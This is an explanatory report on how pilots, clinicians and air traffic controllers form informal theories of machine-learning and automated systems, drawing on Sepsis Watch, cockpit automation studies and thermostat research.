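# Folk Theories of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Professions

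## What a folk theory of machine learning is and how it is measured

A folk theory of machine learning is an informal explanation of how a machine-learning system works, built by people who use or judge the system without formal training in it. Pilots, clinicians, engineers and control-room operators form these theories because they now work with software that their professional education did not cover. The theories matter to safety because they can affect whether a professional accepts, checks or overrides a system's output.

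At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, for example, a program called Sepsis Watch estimates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Nurses on a rapid response team watch the estimates on a tablet and call the emergency physician about patients at high risk. *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows* (Sandhu, 2020) draws on interviews with eight of these nurses and seven emergency physicians. One nurse said that physicians asked on these calls why the program rated a patient high-risk when the patient did not look septic, and that she did not know. In the WIRED article *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*, Dina Sarro, who co-led the nurses, said she also had no good answer for the doctors, because the warning came from an algorithm.

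Staff formed their own theories about the program. According to the WIRED article, one nurse wrongly believed that it searched the medical record for keywords, and one doctor advised coworkers to trust it because it was probably smarter than clinicians. A physician whom Sandhu interviewed thought that blood cultures counted very heavily in the model, because every order for one seemed to prompt a call from the nurses an hour later. This theory is harder to dismiss because the model recalculated risk every hour, which fits the delay. But physicians order blood cultures for patients they already suspect have an infection, whose vital signs and laboratory results could have raised the score without the order. Sandhu recorded the belief but did not test it against the model.

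### Written rules and fitted scores

A rule-based system follows conditions that people have written. One example is the National Early Warning Score, which the Royal College of Physicians in the United Kingdom recommends for detecting deterioration in hospital patients. *Machine Learning Models Versus the National Early Warning Score System* explains that the score compares each vital sign with fixed ranges, assigns points and adds them up. A heart rate of 40 beats a minute or lower adds 3 points. A nurse who wonders why a patient's total rose can check the chart to see which vital sign raised it. Such scores are easy to read but not necessarily accurate. *MEWS++*, a paper on a machine-learning alternative to a similar score, points out that designers choose the thresholds to catch as many emergencies as possible, which produces many false alarms.

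Developers of a machine-learning system fit its behaviour to data instead of writing it out as rules. The Duke team used 42,000 hospital stays and 32 million data points to fit a model that predicts whether a patient will meet the hospital's definition of sepsis within the next four hours. Duke Health says the program uses 86 variables and also detects relationships among them, so no single line on a chart corresponds to a given alert.

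Duke's designers turned the model's continuous risk score into coloured cards: yellow for low risk, orange for medium, red for high, and black for patients who already meet the definition of sepsis. A red card is an estimate about the next few hours, so some patients with red cards will never develop sepsis even if the model performs as designed. One nurse told Sandhu that physicians often missed this. They saw stable vital signs and declined to treat, as though the card described the patient's present condition.

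Errors are also harder to list in advance. An engineer can test a written rule just above and just below its threshold, but has no short list of conditions to try on a fitted model. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes racing drones whose controllers had learned by trial and error. The drones beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily outflew them after a small change to the track, because what the controllers had learned did not carry over.

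Most systems of this kind do not keep learning while in use. The model stays as the developer released it until a new version replaces it. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* reports that the health-records company Epic released a second version of its widely used sepsis model after evaluations found the original much less accurate than marketed. A nurse's beliefs about the first version may not be true of the second.

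Sepsis Watch is a decision support system, which gives a professional an alert, estimate or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Other machine-learning systems, such as the drone controllers, act directly.

### Folk theory, mental model, cultural schema

Anthropologists used the term "folk theory" well before anyone applied it to algorithms. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, studied how Americans understand their thermostats. He called their explanations "folk" because a social group shares them and learns them from everyday experience, and "theory" because they use abstractions that apply to many similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. He contrasted them with institutionalized theories, which specialists acquire from scientific literature or controlled experiments.

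Kempton's main example was the valve theory, which holds that a thermostat works like a gas pedal, so a higher setting makes the furnace produce heat faster. In fact the furnace runs at one rate and the thermostat switches it on and off. Kempton estimated that 25 to 50 percent of Americans held at least part of the valve theory. It served them fairly well, because it correctly predicts that higher settings burn more fuel. By contrast, one informant's husband reasoned from the more accurate switch theory and wrongly concluded that turning the heat down at night saves no fuel.

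Social media researchers later took up the term. In *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, interviews with 40 Facebook users yielded ten folk theories of how the site selects and orders posts. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, studied the metaphors that people hold for Facebook and Twitter. They define a folk theory as a person's "intuitive, causal explanation about a system" that guides thought and action (quoted in *Middle-Aged Video Consumers' Beliefs About Algorithmic Recommendations on YouTube*, 2020). Unlike Kempton's, this definition does not mention a social group. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), which applies the idea to users of semi-autonomous vehicles, adds that people continually revise their theories as they use a system. This report uses "folk theory" for both private and shared beliefs, so the physician's idea about blood cultures counts whether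 or not colleagues repeat it.

The term "mental model" comes from cognitive psychology and means a person's internal picture of a system, which they use to predict what the system will do. A nurse with a mental model of Sepsis Watch can predict whether a card would still be red if the next laboratory result came back normal. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, point out that folk theories are broader and can include beliefs about the builders' motives. Sepsis Watch prompted such beliefs. According to one nurse, some physicians reacted to the first calls by asking whether this was a "lawsuit type of thing", because they feared malpractice claims if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. Such a belief may well change how a physician responds to a score, even though it doesn't help them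 predict the next one.

A cultural schema is a simple pattern of expectation shared across a profession, such as "automation does the work, so skills fade". The idea belongs to the anthropological study of cultural models. Kempton (1987) classed folk theories as one type of cultural model in the chapter version of *Two theories of home heat control*. A schema shapes what a pilot expects of a new system before using it, but unlike a theory, it doesn't explain how the system works.

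### Knowing how it works, and knowing when it is right

One of Sandhu's physicians had noticed that many false alarms concerned patients with flare-ups of chronic lung disease. This is a belief about the error boundary, the line between the cases a system handles well and those it handles badly. A person can hold such a belief without knowing how the model computes a score. The same physician recalled at least two patients who went to intensive care without any call from Sepsis Watch. Human-factors researchers call this an automation surprise, an event in which automation does something its operator did not expect.

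Understanding how a system works does not necessarily help people catch its errors. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 48 people with little experience of AI writing assistants used one to write a cover letter. Half first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the others watched a video that also explained how it works. Some of the assistant's suggestions contained spelling and grammar mistakes planted by the researchers. Those who saw the fuller explanation understood the system better and found it easier to use, but they tended to accept a larger share of the flawed suggestions, and their letters contained more grammatical errors. The size of the effect is uncertain because the results of an eight-person pilot had leaned the other way, and writing a cover letter is very different from safety-critical work. The result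 is still evidence against assuming that people supervise a system better when it is better explained to them.

Trust in a system also differs from reliance on it, which means acting on its output. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* (Ewals, Heesterbeek and colleagues, 2024) treats trust as a user's confidence in a system's advice and willingness to act on it, and separately records whether the user does act. Some Duke physicians who distrusted an alert nevertheless watched the patient more closely or ordered tests sooner. Workplace rules can also lead to reliance. Scientific American describes a Nevada emergency department where an AI sepsis alert set off a protocol and a charge nurse ordered intravenous fluids for an elderly woman. Adam Hart, the nurse at the bedside, saw a dialysis catheter, judged that the fluid could end up in her lungs,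 and refused to give it. A physician ordered a drug to raise her blood pressure instead. The charge nurse's order alone does not show whether she or he trusted the software or was simply following the protocol.

Reliance becomes automation bias when a person follows a wrong output, or misses a problem the system did not flag, because they relied on the system instead of checking for themselves. The WIRED article mentions a study in which experienced doctors sometimes changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one because of mole-classifying software.

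### What is particular to safety-critical professions

A Facebook user with a mistaken theory sees the wrong posts, whereas pilots and physicians hold licences, follow written procedures and are personally responsible for the outcome, even when they cannot find out why a system raised an alert. Their licences certify skill in flying or medicine, so an expert in either field may still be a layperson about the model. Onboarding (structured instruction on a system's abilities and limits before first use) can narrow this gap, but it is often uneven. At Duke, nurses received extensive in-person training, while physicians heard about the program in faculty meetings and by email.

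Serious failures are also rare, so users learn little about them from experience. Suppose a system fails badly in one case out of 1,000, independently each time. Someone who has used it on 200 cases has about an 82 percent chance (0.999 to the power of 200) of never having seen such a failure. Tinkering, or informally varying the inputs to see how a system responds, is risky when the inputs belong to a real patient or a flight in progress. Aviation and medicine partly make up for this with organised incident reporting, through which people can learn about failures they did not witness.

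### Five ways to measure a theory

Researchers cannot observe a folk theory directly, so they infer it from what people say, how they answer set questions, what they predict or what they do.

Interviews are the best way to learn what a folk theory contains. They can uncover beliefs that researchers would not have thought to ask about, such as the keyword theory at Duke. But they do not show how common a belief is. Sandhu, for example, interviewed 15 volunteers, four of whom had helped to develop the program. Interviews also do not normally establish whether a belief is true. Popowski and colleagues observe that researchers who elicit folk theories care more about what the theories reveal about users' perceptions than about whether they are correct. An interview can even create the theory it records. Kempton's most articulate valve theorist, a man he calls Bill, produced a partial switch (or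 feedback) theory under questioning. Seven months later Bill, who had since forgotten the theory, told him, "I didn't have the feedback theory until your questioning forced it upon me."

Attitude surveys reach far more people. French and Hancock drew on samples of 3,375, 1,547 and 1,597. A survey can establish how many nurses in a hospital trust a system, feel they understand it or worry about it, and how those figures differ between groups. It does not measure whether their understanding is accurate. A nurse who holds the keyword-search theory and a data scientist who fitted the model can both tick "strongly agree" beside "I understand how this system works". Self-reports can also be too modest. Bill had a complete working account of his thermostat and elaborate rules for using it, yet he called himself ignorant of such devices. A study that reports high confidence as understanding therefore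 claims too much.

A knowledge quiz does have an answer key, and researchers can give it before and after teaching. Ewals and colleagues put four such questions into one version of their onboarding tutorial and gave radiologists feedback on whether they understood the system correctly. A quiz tests only the facts its writers chose. If those facts are about how the system works, the score may be a poor measure of how well people use it. For example, someone who thinks a thermostat works like a valve would fail a quiz on furnaces and still heat the house competently. Questions about known weaknesses are more useful, but they can't cover weaknesses that haven't been found.

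In a prediction task, people say what the system will do next, and researchers compare their answers with what it does. Popowski and colleagues ran one with 1,250 American laypeople and 25 algorithms for ranking political posts. Each participant saw a feed that one algorithm had ordered, practised with feedback, and then judged which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher. Guessing would give 50 percent accuracy. Participants averaged 85 percent when the algorithm followed a familiar, unified concept and applied it much as a person would, and 54 percent when any of those conditions failed. Some of the predictable algorithms used a large language model, so complexity alone did not prevent people from predicting an algorithm's behaviour.

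The same experiment shows a weakness of the method. Eight percent of participants scored 80 percent or better with a theory that matched the algorithm poorly or not at all. One woman ranked shorter posts higher and got 87 percent right, although her algorithm used likes, retweets and views and ignored length. Length happened to correlate with the true ranking in those posts. Such a theory works only while the correlation holds, and the physician's theory about blood cultures could be one. The researchers also chose pairs that were far apart in the ranking, so they didn't test close calls. Predicting an output also differs from predicting whether it will be correct. A nurse could predict every red card and still not know which ones to doubt, so researchers studying the error boundary have to ask about errors.

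Simulator scenarios come closest to real work. Researchers give a professional a realistic task, make the system fail and record what happens, as they have long done with pilots and older cockpit automation. This measures reliance directly and lets researchers study failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. It does not reveal the belief behind the action. Kempton had the same problem with recordings of real thermostats in New Jersey. In one house somebody changed the setting almost every waking hour, as a valve theorist might, but he had not interviewed the residents and acknowledged that a family disagreement about the temperature could produce the same pattern. Bill believed that a high setting would warm the house faster but thought it sinful to use one, so he sometimes chose the temperature he wanted and put up with the cold until the house reached it, just as a believer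 in the switch theory would. In a simulator, a pilot who leaves the automation engaged may trust it, may be following procedure or may be too busy to intervene. An interview after the run can help separate these explanations, but by then the pilot has seen the system fail and may explain the decision with a theory formed after the failure.

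## What professions carry over from older automation

Interviewing people before they have used a system avoids this problem, because they have not yet seen it fail. *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, a paper from the laboratory of the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins at the University of California, San Diego, describes such interviews. The researchers visited a major American airline's training centre and spoke to pilots who had just begun learning to fly the Airbus A320 and A319, heavily automated airliners that none of them had flown. Several had flown other automated aircraft, such as the Boeing 737-300, and the rest came from older types such as the DC-8. The researchers asked open-ended questions about each pilot's career and what he expected of the Airbus.

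Pilots with and without experience of automated aircraft voiced the same sorts of concerns, so the concerns cannot all have come from flying such aircraft. The researchers proposed that airline pilots share a body of belief about automation and draw on it when asked what they expect. The researchers did not report how many pilots took part or how often each group raised each concern, so the similarity is their judgement.

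### What the trainees expected

Most of the pilots' remarks fit one cultural schema, which runs from the properties of automation to the nature of the experience to the consequences for the pilot. In the favourable version, "it does everything", so "you don't do anything", which "makes flying easier". In the unfavourable version, the pilot is "not flying, just monitoring", and "skills erode". The pilots reasoned the same way about conventional aircraft, saying that flying by hand keeps them "more involved" and so more aware of how the flight is going.

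The researchers also found a schema they called "spoiled", which is not specific to aviation. In this schema, people learn to cope in normal life, lose that ability when life becomes easy, and struggle when they have to go back. Applied to the Airbus, this meant that automation "makes you lazy" and that it would be "difficult to go back" to a conventional aircraft.

Both schemas are expectations about the job and include no account of how the software works. The trainees also had ideas about how the automation might go wrong. It has many modes, which are different ways of controlling the aircraft's speed and path, each with its own rules. Some pilots expected modes to "pop up" and leave them asking, "why is this thing not descending?" Another view was that correct procedure would prevent such surprises, since it was "just a matter of having all the buttons pushed the right way". Some pilots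 worried about who would be in charge, and one did not want "a computer interpreting what I do".

Other pilots have brought similar expectations to training. Earl Wiener, Rebecca Chute and John Moses studied Continental Airlines pilots who were moving to the Boeing 757, which for most was their first aircraft with a "glass cockpit", or computer-driven displays (Flight Safety Foundation, *Flight Safety Digest*, 1999). They gave 147 pilots a questionnaire on the first day of the course, and 99 also completed two later ones. The pilots were generally positive about automation but worried about losing basic flying skills and having too little time to look out of the window. Wiener and his co-authors thought the pilots were positive partly because automation had by then proved itself to a sceptical profession, and partly because of good morale at the airline and two popular managers.

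Bender and Hayden (2025) interviewed seven trainees and four flight instructors aged 19 to 27 for *Investigating Young Pilots' Perception, Training, and Reliance on Automation*, a more recent but much smaller study. The instructors said they had to correct students who believed that with automation they could "sit back and relax". That belief is close to the first two steps of the A320 trainees' schema, although here it was instructors who attributed it to their students.

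### Schemas and survey answers

If pilots share these schemas, the schemas should also influence how they answer questionnaires. Hutchins's group tested this with statements Wiener had written for an earlier survey. *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989) reports a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two American airlines. The crews were enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how automation affected their workload, their errors and their ability to manage the flight.

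In the autumn of 1998, Hutchins, Holder and Hayward, in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation*, asked Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at another airline to rate their agreement with 15 of Wiener's statements and one new one on a five-point scale. Pilots returned 575 of the 2,909 questionnaires sent out, and 562 were usable. (The later paper gives the number sent as 2,029 in one place, but the original report consistently has 2,909.) The respondents had on average about 3,000 hours in automated aircraft. Their answers largely matched those Wiener had collected a decade earlier.

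The pilots' answers to some statements formed a single peak, while their answers to others formed two. The researchers tried to explain the difference with the schemas from the A320 interviews. They reasoned that a statement would produce one peak if the beliefs it brought to mind all supported the same answer. If it brought to mind conflicting beliefs held by different pilots, it would produce two peaks with few neutral answers between them. If individual pilots held both beliefs, many answers would be neutral.

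For example, one statement was "I use the automation mainly because my company wants me to." Pilots take pride in making their own decisions, and the researchers found no shared belief that would encourage them to agree, so they predicted one peak in the responses. Another statement was about concern over losing flying skills from too much automation. The "skills erode" schema encourages pilots to agree, but they are also proud of their skills, and many say they fly by hand to preserve them, so the researchers predicted two peaks. Both predictions matched the data.

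The researchers made ten predictions and counted nine as correct. They were wrong about the statement on whether automation frees pilots to manage the flight, where they expected responses to be somewhat divided but found a single peak. They made no predictions for the other six statements because the interviews provided too little evidence.

Nine correct predictions out of ten is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers had already examined the survey data and failed to find a pattern in the statements that would explain the shapes, so they were not predicting unseen results. The answers to six of the ten statements had two peaks, so guessing "two peaks" every time would have scored six. In three of the nine successes, the second peak was only slight. Several predictions relied on both the schemas from the interviews and pilots' professional pride, which the researchers knew about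 from elsewhere. The exercise shows that shared beliefs could account for the answers, but a proper test would need predictions made before anyone had seen the data.

The researchers concluded that surveys measure an unknown mixture of shared belief and personal experience, and that studying how pilots use automation should involve watching them fly. Their own survey found evidence of both. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft were less likely to say that the automation still surprised them or that it had modes they did not understand. Total flying hours did not show this relationship. Pilots may therefore start with shared beliefs about automation and change them with experience in the cockpit, though a survey taken at one time cannot rule out other explanations, such as pilots who were uncomfortable with the automation moving to other aircraft.

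Hutchins and colleagues also looked for the main dimensions along which pilots differed. The largest was how comfortable they were with automation. The second, which surprised the researchers, accounted for 11 percent of the variation. Pilots at one end of it reported being surprised by the automation and not understanding some of its modes, yet also said it helped them stay ahead of the airplane. The researchers called this dimension "magic", a word they had heard pilots use for automation in interviews and in flight. Someone who thinks this way believes the system works but has no idea why. Pilots with more hours in automated aircraft scored lower on this dimension, and the researchers suggested that "magic" might serve beginners until they develop a fuller theory.

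### Surprises with the flight management system

In Wiener's survey, about 55 percent of the 757 pilots with more than a year's experience on the aircraft agreed that its automation still surprised them, and about 20 percent agreed that they did not understand all its modes and features. These figures do not show what surprised the pilots. For *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (1993), Sarter and Woods put the same two statements to Boeing 737-300 pilots and also asked them to describe actual incidents. They sent the questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline and received 135 replies. Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages below may not hold for the whole airline.

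| Percentage who agreed | All 135 pilots | Under 1,200 hours on the 737-300 | No earlier glass-cockpit experience (104 pilots) | Earlier glass-cockpit experience (19 pilots) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Things still happen that surprise me | 67 | 79 | 72 | 42 |
| There are modes and features I don't understand | 45 | 51 | 54 | 11 |

Only 19 pilots in the survey had already flown a glass cockpit, but they reported far fewer gaps in their understanding. In the A320 interviews, earlier experience made no apparent difference, although those interviews were about what automation does to a pilot's job, while the survey covered a particular system. Experience with one flight management system may teach pilots a good deal about the next without changing their belief that automation erodes skills.

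The flight management system is the computer that can steer an airliner along a planned route and control its climb and descent. Pilots can type a whole flight plan into a keyboard unit or turn knobs on a separate panel to set a single target, such as an altitude. The system is rule-based, meaning that it follows written logic, but it is very complicated. Hutchins and colleagues noted that the diagrams of autoflight logic typically run to dozens of pages and are probably too complex for even the engineers who drew them to understand easily.

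One incident in the survey shows how an automation surprise develops. The crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet and had typed that altitude into the computer's flight plan. Air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000 feet instead. They did so but did not correct the altitude in the computer. Later the aircraft reached the point where the display showed the descent should begin. The autopilot, the automatic throttles and the vertical navigation mode, which flies the planned descent, were all on, but the aircraft stayed level.

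By the time the pilots worked out that the old cruise altitude was the cause, their speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots and they had flown past the descent point, so they were too high. When they started the descent, the computer commanded 6,000 feet per minute to get back to the planned path. The steep descent triggered an alert at air traffic control, and the aircraft accelerated to its maximum permitted speed.

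No component had failed. The crew apparently assumed that the aircraft would descend if the right modes were on and it reached the displayed point. That assumption holds on most flights, so they had little reason to question it. Other pilots in the survey had been surprised by the same behaviour, but in their case the cause was that they had not set a lower altitude on the knob panel. The system will not take the aircraft below the altitude set there. A pilot who had learned from one of these incidents could still misdiagnose the other.

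Sarter and Woods received nine reports of descents that did not begin. In another 25, pilots said they could not picture the descent path the computer had calculated, so they sometimes could not anticipate what the computer would do. In 28 reports, the system changed modes without a command from the crew. The most common complaint, with 54 reports, was that the keyboard unit rejected an entry. The airline was using three slightly different versions of the software, which required different formats for the same instruction.

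Pilots also had a theory about the system's structure. Engineers had built the keyboard unit and the knob panel as parts of one integrated system, but pilots spoke of them as two, and "escaped" to the panel when the keyboard became too complicated or time was short. This two-system theory hides interactions like the one that can prevent a descent. Like the valve theory of the thermostat, it gets the mechanism wrong but still leads to sensible behaviour most of the time. The modes that pilots select on the panel mostly do what the pilot has just asked and then hold that target, whereas the keyboard unit can set off a long sequence of automatic actions.

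### What pilots knew when the situation changed

Sarter and Woods then built the reported problems into a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Twenty pilots flew it one at a time in a 737-300 training simulator. Fourteen had line experience on the aircraft and averaged about 1,000 glass-cockpit hours, and six were finishing their training for it. An instructor acted as the other pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what each pilot did and asked questions at quiet moments.

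Fewer than six of the 20 had trouble with any of the routine tasks, such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern. More than 14 had trouble with each of seven others. Three of these were unusual situations: an abandoned takeoff, an urgent need to switch off the automatic approach mode, and the loss of the radio signal that guides the descent to the runway. The other four concerned ordinary operation, such as which mode indications appear during takeoff or how the system controls speed during a planned descent.

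Sarter and Woods asked pilots how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on. Sixteen pilots said they would pull the throttles back, reverse the engines and brake. They did not mention switching off the automatic throttles, which below 64 knots would push the levers forward again, towards takeoff power. Four pilots gave the right answer, but one of them knew it only as standard procedure and could not explain it. The majority's answer would suit an aircraft whose throttles stay where the pilot puts them. It may be a habit from older aircraft, but Sarter and Woods did not investigate where it came from.

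Only three pilots could name all three ways of switching off the automatic approach mode once it had locked on to the runway's guidance signals, and seven could name none. A crew might need to switch the mode off immediately to avoid another aircraft. Line experience made a major difference to only three of the tasks in the scenario. In one, all six trainees failed to say what the system does if the pilot commands too steep a climb, compared with five of the 14 experienced pilots.

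Some pilots had the relevant knowledge but could not apply it. While observing training courses for the same aircraft, Sarter and Woods had met pilots who could describe what the automatic throttles do during a normal takeoff but could not work out what this meant for an abandoned takeoff. Psychologists call this inert knowledge. Such a pilot would pass a quiz, so quizzes can overstate understanding.

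Other pilots had not realised that there were gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suspected that pilots overestimate their understanding, because the simulator exposed more and worse problems, particularly among experienced pilots, than the surveys had led them to expect. The comparison is rough, because they had chosen situations they already knew to be difficult, while the survey had asked different pilots a general question. But the suggested explanation is plausible, because a pilot who sticks to a few familiar methods rarely encounters the cases that would reveal a gap.

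### Earlier software in primary care

Doctors and nurses also meet machine learning after years of using other software. *Exploring Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Primary Care* (Bogdanffy, Mundzic and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 qualitative studies from six countries, in which 238 clinicians discussed AI in interviews, focus groups and workshops. In two of the studies, both Canadian, clinicians connected scepticism about AI with bad experiences when electronic health records were introduced. These systems mainly store and display information and do not need to predict anything, so the clinicians probably carried over an expectation about what new software does to a working day rather than a belief about how AI works.

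There is little evidence linking clinicians' scepticism to their experience of health records. Bogdanffy and colleagues expressed high confidence in a broader finding that scepticism depends on several factors, including previous experience, age, personal interests and available time, but they rated the list as a whole. The part about health records comes from studies with 10 and 21 clinicians, who gave their own views on where scepticism comes from. Nobody measured whether clinicians with worse experiences of health records were more sceptical.

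Two studies in the synthesis included clinicians with direct experience of decision support systems without machine learning. Ahearn and Kerr (2003) held focus groups with 22 Australian general practitioners about the prompts in their prescribing software, and some said the software left out important information. Shibl and colleagues (2013) studied 37 Australian general practitioners, some of whom had received inaccurate information from such systems or found that the systems interrupted their train of thought. Clinicians in later studies of more advanced AI voiced similar worries about wrong output and disrupted work. These worries may have carried over from the older systems, but they are also reasonable worries about any new clinical software, and the later studies involved different people.

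The doctors in the study by Shibl and colleagues also said they would trust a system if it drew on the work of a well-known physician or author, and they were not concerned about how it had been developed or by whom. This makes sense for rule-based software, because an expert's reputation is a fair guide to the quality of the rules they wrote, but much less for machine learning, where quality depends on the data the developers chose and what they trained the model to predict. A Duke physician would have learned very little from a famous name on Sepsis Watch about which patients it would miss. By contrast, Helenason and colleagues interviewed 15 Swedish general practitioners for a 2024 study of a machine-learning tool for detecting melanoma, and some said that scientific proof or validation by other health professionals would increase their trust.

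The synthesis covers both old and new technology because it included any system that the original researchers had called AI. The three oldest studies, from 2003, 2012 and 2013, concerned software without machine learning and supplied 98 of the 238 clinicians. Findings that pool all 13 studies are therefore partly about the older tools, and cannot show how experience with those tools affects views of machine learning.

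Some of the clinicians' expectations resemble the pilots' schemas. Participants in one study feared that inexperienced clinicians would become less proficient if AI automated their tasks, much as pilots expected that "skills erode". In a workshop with 16 Australian general practitioners about an AI system that would write their notes, one predicted that doctors would end up assisting the AI and answering "yes, no, yes, no", which resembles the pilots' schema of "not flying, just monitoring". Another did not want to give up writing because "it's a thinking process", just as pilots believed that flying by hand kept them aware of the situation.

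### From the cockpit to machine learning

Wiener wrote in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the findings of cockpit research "probably apply equally" to nuclear power, medicine and manufacturing. Those findings were that automation reduces physical work but demands more planning and monitoring, and that it creates opportunities for new and more serious errors.

Beliefs about work and skill are the strongest candidates for having carried over, since clinicians discussing AI express similar ones. But clinicians may not have got these beliefs from older automation. The A320 researchers pointed out that people in all walks of life say they are "rusty" when they have not practised something. A doctor who expects AI to erode skills may be applying this everyday idea without ever having used an automated system.

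Findings about how people understand a mechanism are harder to transfer to machine learning. The flight management system does resemble a machine-learning system in that its users cannot, in practice, follow its logic. They learn procedures that work, build a simplified theory and discover its gaps when something unusual happens. There is no obvious reason why nurses using a fitted model would behave differently. Like the flight management system, a fitted model can also be predictable. If nobody has updated it, it will often give the same score every time for the same patient data.

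Machine learning differs from older automation in what a user can find out after a surprise. The 737 crew found a single wrong entry that fully explained why their aircraft had not descended, and could avoid the same mistake on the next flight. A nurse puzzled by a red card on Sepsis Watch may find no such entry. Someone used to rule-based alarms may still look for one, as some clinicians did when they assumed that a machine-learning sepsis alert had fixed thresholds. The pilots' belief that pushing the right buttons prevents surprises could also mislead users of machine learning, since a fitted model can be wrong even when staff enter every value correctly.

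The errors also differ in kind. In most of the incidents that Sarter and Woods collected, the flight management system worked as its designers intended, but the pilots misunderstood what it was meant to do. A pilot who fully understood its logic would have foreseen the missed descent, whereas a nurse who fully understood Sepsis Watch still would not know which high-risk patients will develop sepsis. The cockpit studies therefore offer good evidence about how professionals misunderstand what a system is doing, but almost none about how they learn its error boundary.

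Pilots also have a fallback that clinicians may lack. Six of Bender and Hayden's seven trainees said that when automation gave them trouble, they disconnected it and flew by hand, and Sarter and Woods's pilots could switch to a simpler mode. In both cases, pilots take over a task they know how to do and can see from the instruments whether it is going well. A physician who disregards a sepsis score goes back to judging the patient unaided and may have to wait hours to learn whether the score was right.

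## How trials, consumer products and colleagues' stories build a theory

Some clinicians learn how a system behaves without waiting for outcomes, by changing the inputs and watching how the output changes. Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) describe this tinkering in Dutch hospitals in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*. They reanalysed 2024 interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts, originally held to find out what information clinicians want about decision support systems. Where there was little onboarding, clinicians had tried different inputs, sometimes with invented patients before using the system in practice and sometimes with real patients.

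One clinician said that for an 80-year-old who seems fitter than most people of that age, they would enter an age of 70 to see how a more vigorous patient would respond to the planned treatment. The reasoning, given elsewhere in the interviews, is that some people in their 60s function like people well over 70, so a clinician should be free to interpret a patient's age.

### What changing an input can reveal

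A trial like this shows how strongly the output depends on one entry for one patient. Suppose the estimated risk of a serious complication is 30 percent at age 80 and 18 percent at age 70. The clinician learns that age strongly affects this model's estimate, and that the choice of treatment may depend on how well the patient's age reflects his health. If the estimate barely changed, the clinician could stop worrying about age.

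The trial does not show that 18 percent is the right figure. The developers fitted the model to people who really were 70, and a healthy 80-year-old may differ from them in ways that affect the treatment. The model may also include another measure of fitness, such as kidney function, so entering a lower age would count the same advantage twice. The result may not hold for the next patient, because the effect of age in a fitted model can depend on the other values entered. A clinician who already favours a treatment could also keep trying ages until the output supports it.

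The trial does not involve any patient's actual outcome, so it cannot show which cases the model gets wrong. A hospital could find out by running the model on its own past patients and comparing the estimates with what happened to them. The AI experts said clinicians also want this kind of local test. The test could also show whether the model predicts well for some groups of patients and badly for others. One expert's impression was that most doctors overlook such differences and assume a model's accuracy score applies to all their patients, but nobody measured this.

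The study shows that some clinicians tinker, but not how many. Only eight of the 26 clinicians invited took part, the interviewers had not planned to ask about tinkering, and Mingels and colleagues warn that their findings on it may mainly reflect enthusiasts. Tinkering also requires a system that accepts typed entries, so a nurse who only receives a coloured card on a tablet has no inputs to vary.

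Air traffic controllers can watch what their tools do over many shifts, though they can hardly experiment on real aircraft. For *Trustworthy AI*, Procter and Rouncefield (2025) observed controllers in two operations rooms in the United Kingdom and held discussions with 12 of them. The controllers use software that warns them when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. One controller said that at least half of the potential conflicts it showed for a climbing aircraft "were never conflicts", so controllers had to get good at picking out the real ones. Another judged that 90 percent of what a tool did was "spot on", but had learned to be cautious in particular situations after being "caught out".

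Both controllers were describing an error boundary they had learned from experience. Their percentages are impressions, and they may have been talking about different tools, since the researchers removed the tools' names. These were existing conflict alerts, not the AI agents that a British research project is developing to manage aircraft. Controllers cannot yet learn about such agents on the job because, according to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), no system in operation anywhere automates their decisions.

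### The artificial co-pilot

When a technology is not yet in use, a professional may have only a prototype to judge it by. For *Pilot Attitudes Toward AI in the Cockpit* (2021), Zhang, Liu and Hußmann interviewed four experienced pilots, three of them test pilots with a background in fighter aircraft and one who had flown for an airline. One had tried a research prototype of an intelligent assistant. He said that if it had been a co-pilot, he would have thrown him out of the flight deck, because it did not anticipate what might be the correct action. He said it "was not intelligent" and was "just basically a regulator". Another pilot had met several people working on a "cognitive co-pilot" and said, "I have never seen anything!"

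The pilots' reports are fair accounts of what they had seen, but a poor guide to what an airline might eventually install. Test pilots try systems before they are finished, and many of those systems will be improved or abandoned. All four pilots were still open to AI in principle and could imagine it helping to diagnose faults or suggest options.

The pilots spoke of AI as a single agent and compared it to a human colleague. One said it "must fear for own life", and another referred to "the AI human". They therefore asked whether it could do what a co-pilot does, such as understand another pilot's intentions and think ahead. But a future cockpit might contain several programs, perhaps one that recognises runways in camera images and another that predicts fuel use. Each would make errors under different conditions, so a pilot with a single opinion of "the AI" would probably be wrong about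 at least one of them.

The comparison with a colleague also fails when a pilot wants to know how good the system is. One interviewee said he could talk to a young co-pilot to set expectations, and asked how anyone would do that with AI.

Four interviews cannot show how common this picture is, and the interviewers may have encouraged it. Besides automation and AI, they asked about crew cooperation, which could have made the interviewees think of co-pilots. *Position* (2024), however, offers a general explanation for the picture. Drawing on psychological research, it argues that people interpret an opaque technology through the example they know best, their own experience of being human. The paper extends this argument to AI experts, who are under pressure to appear competent.

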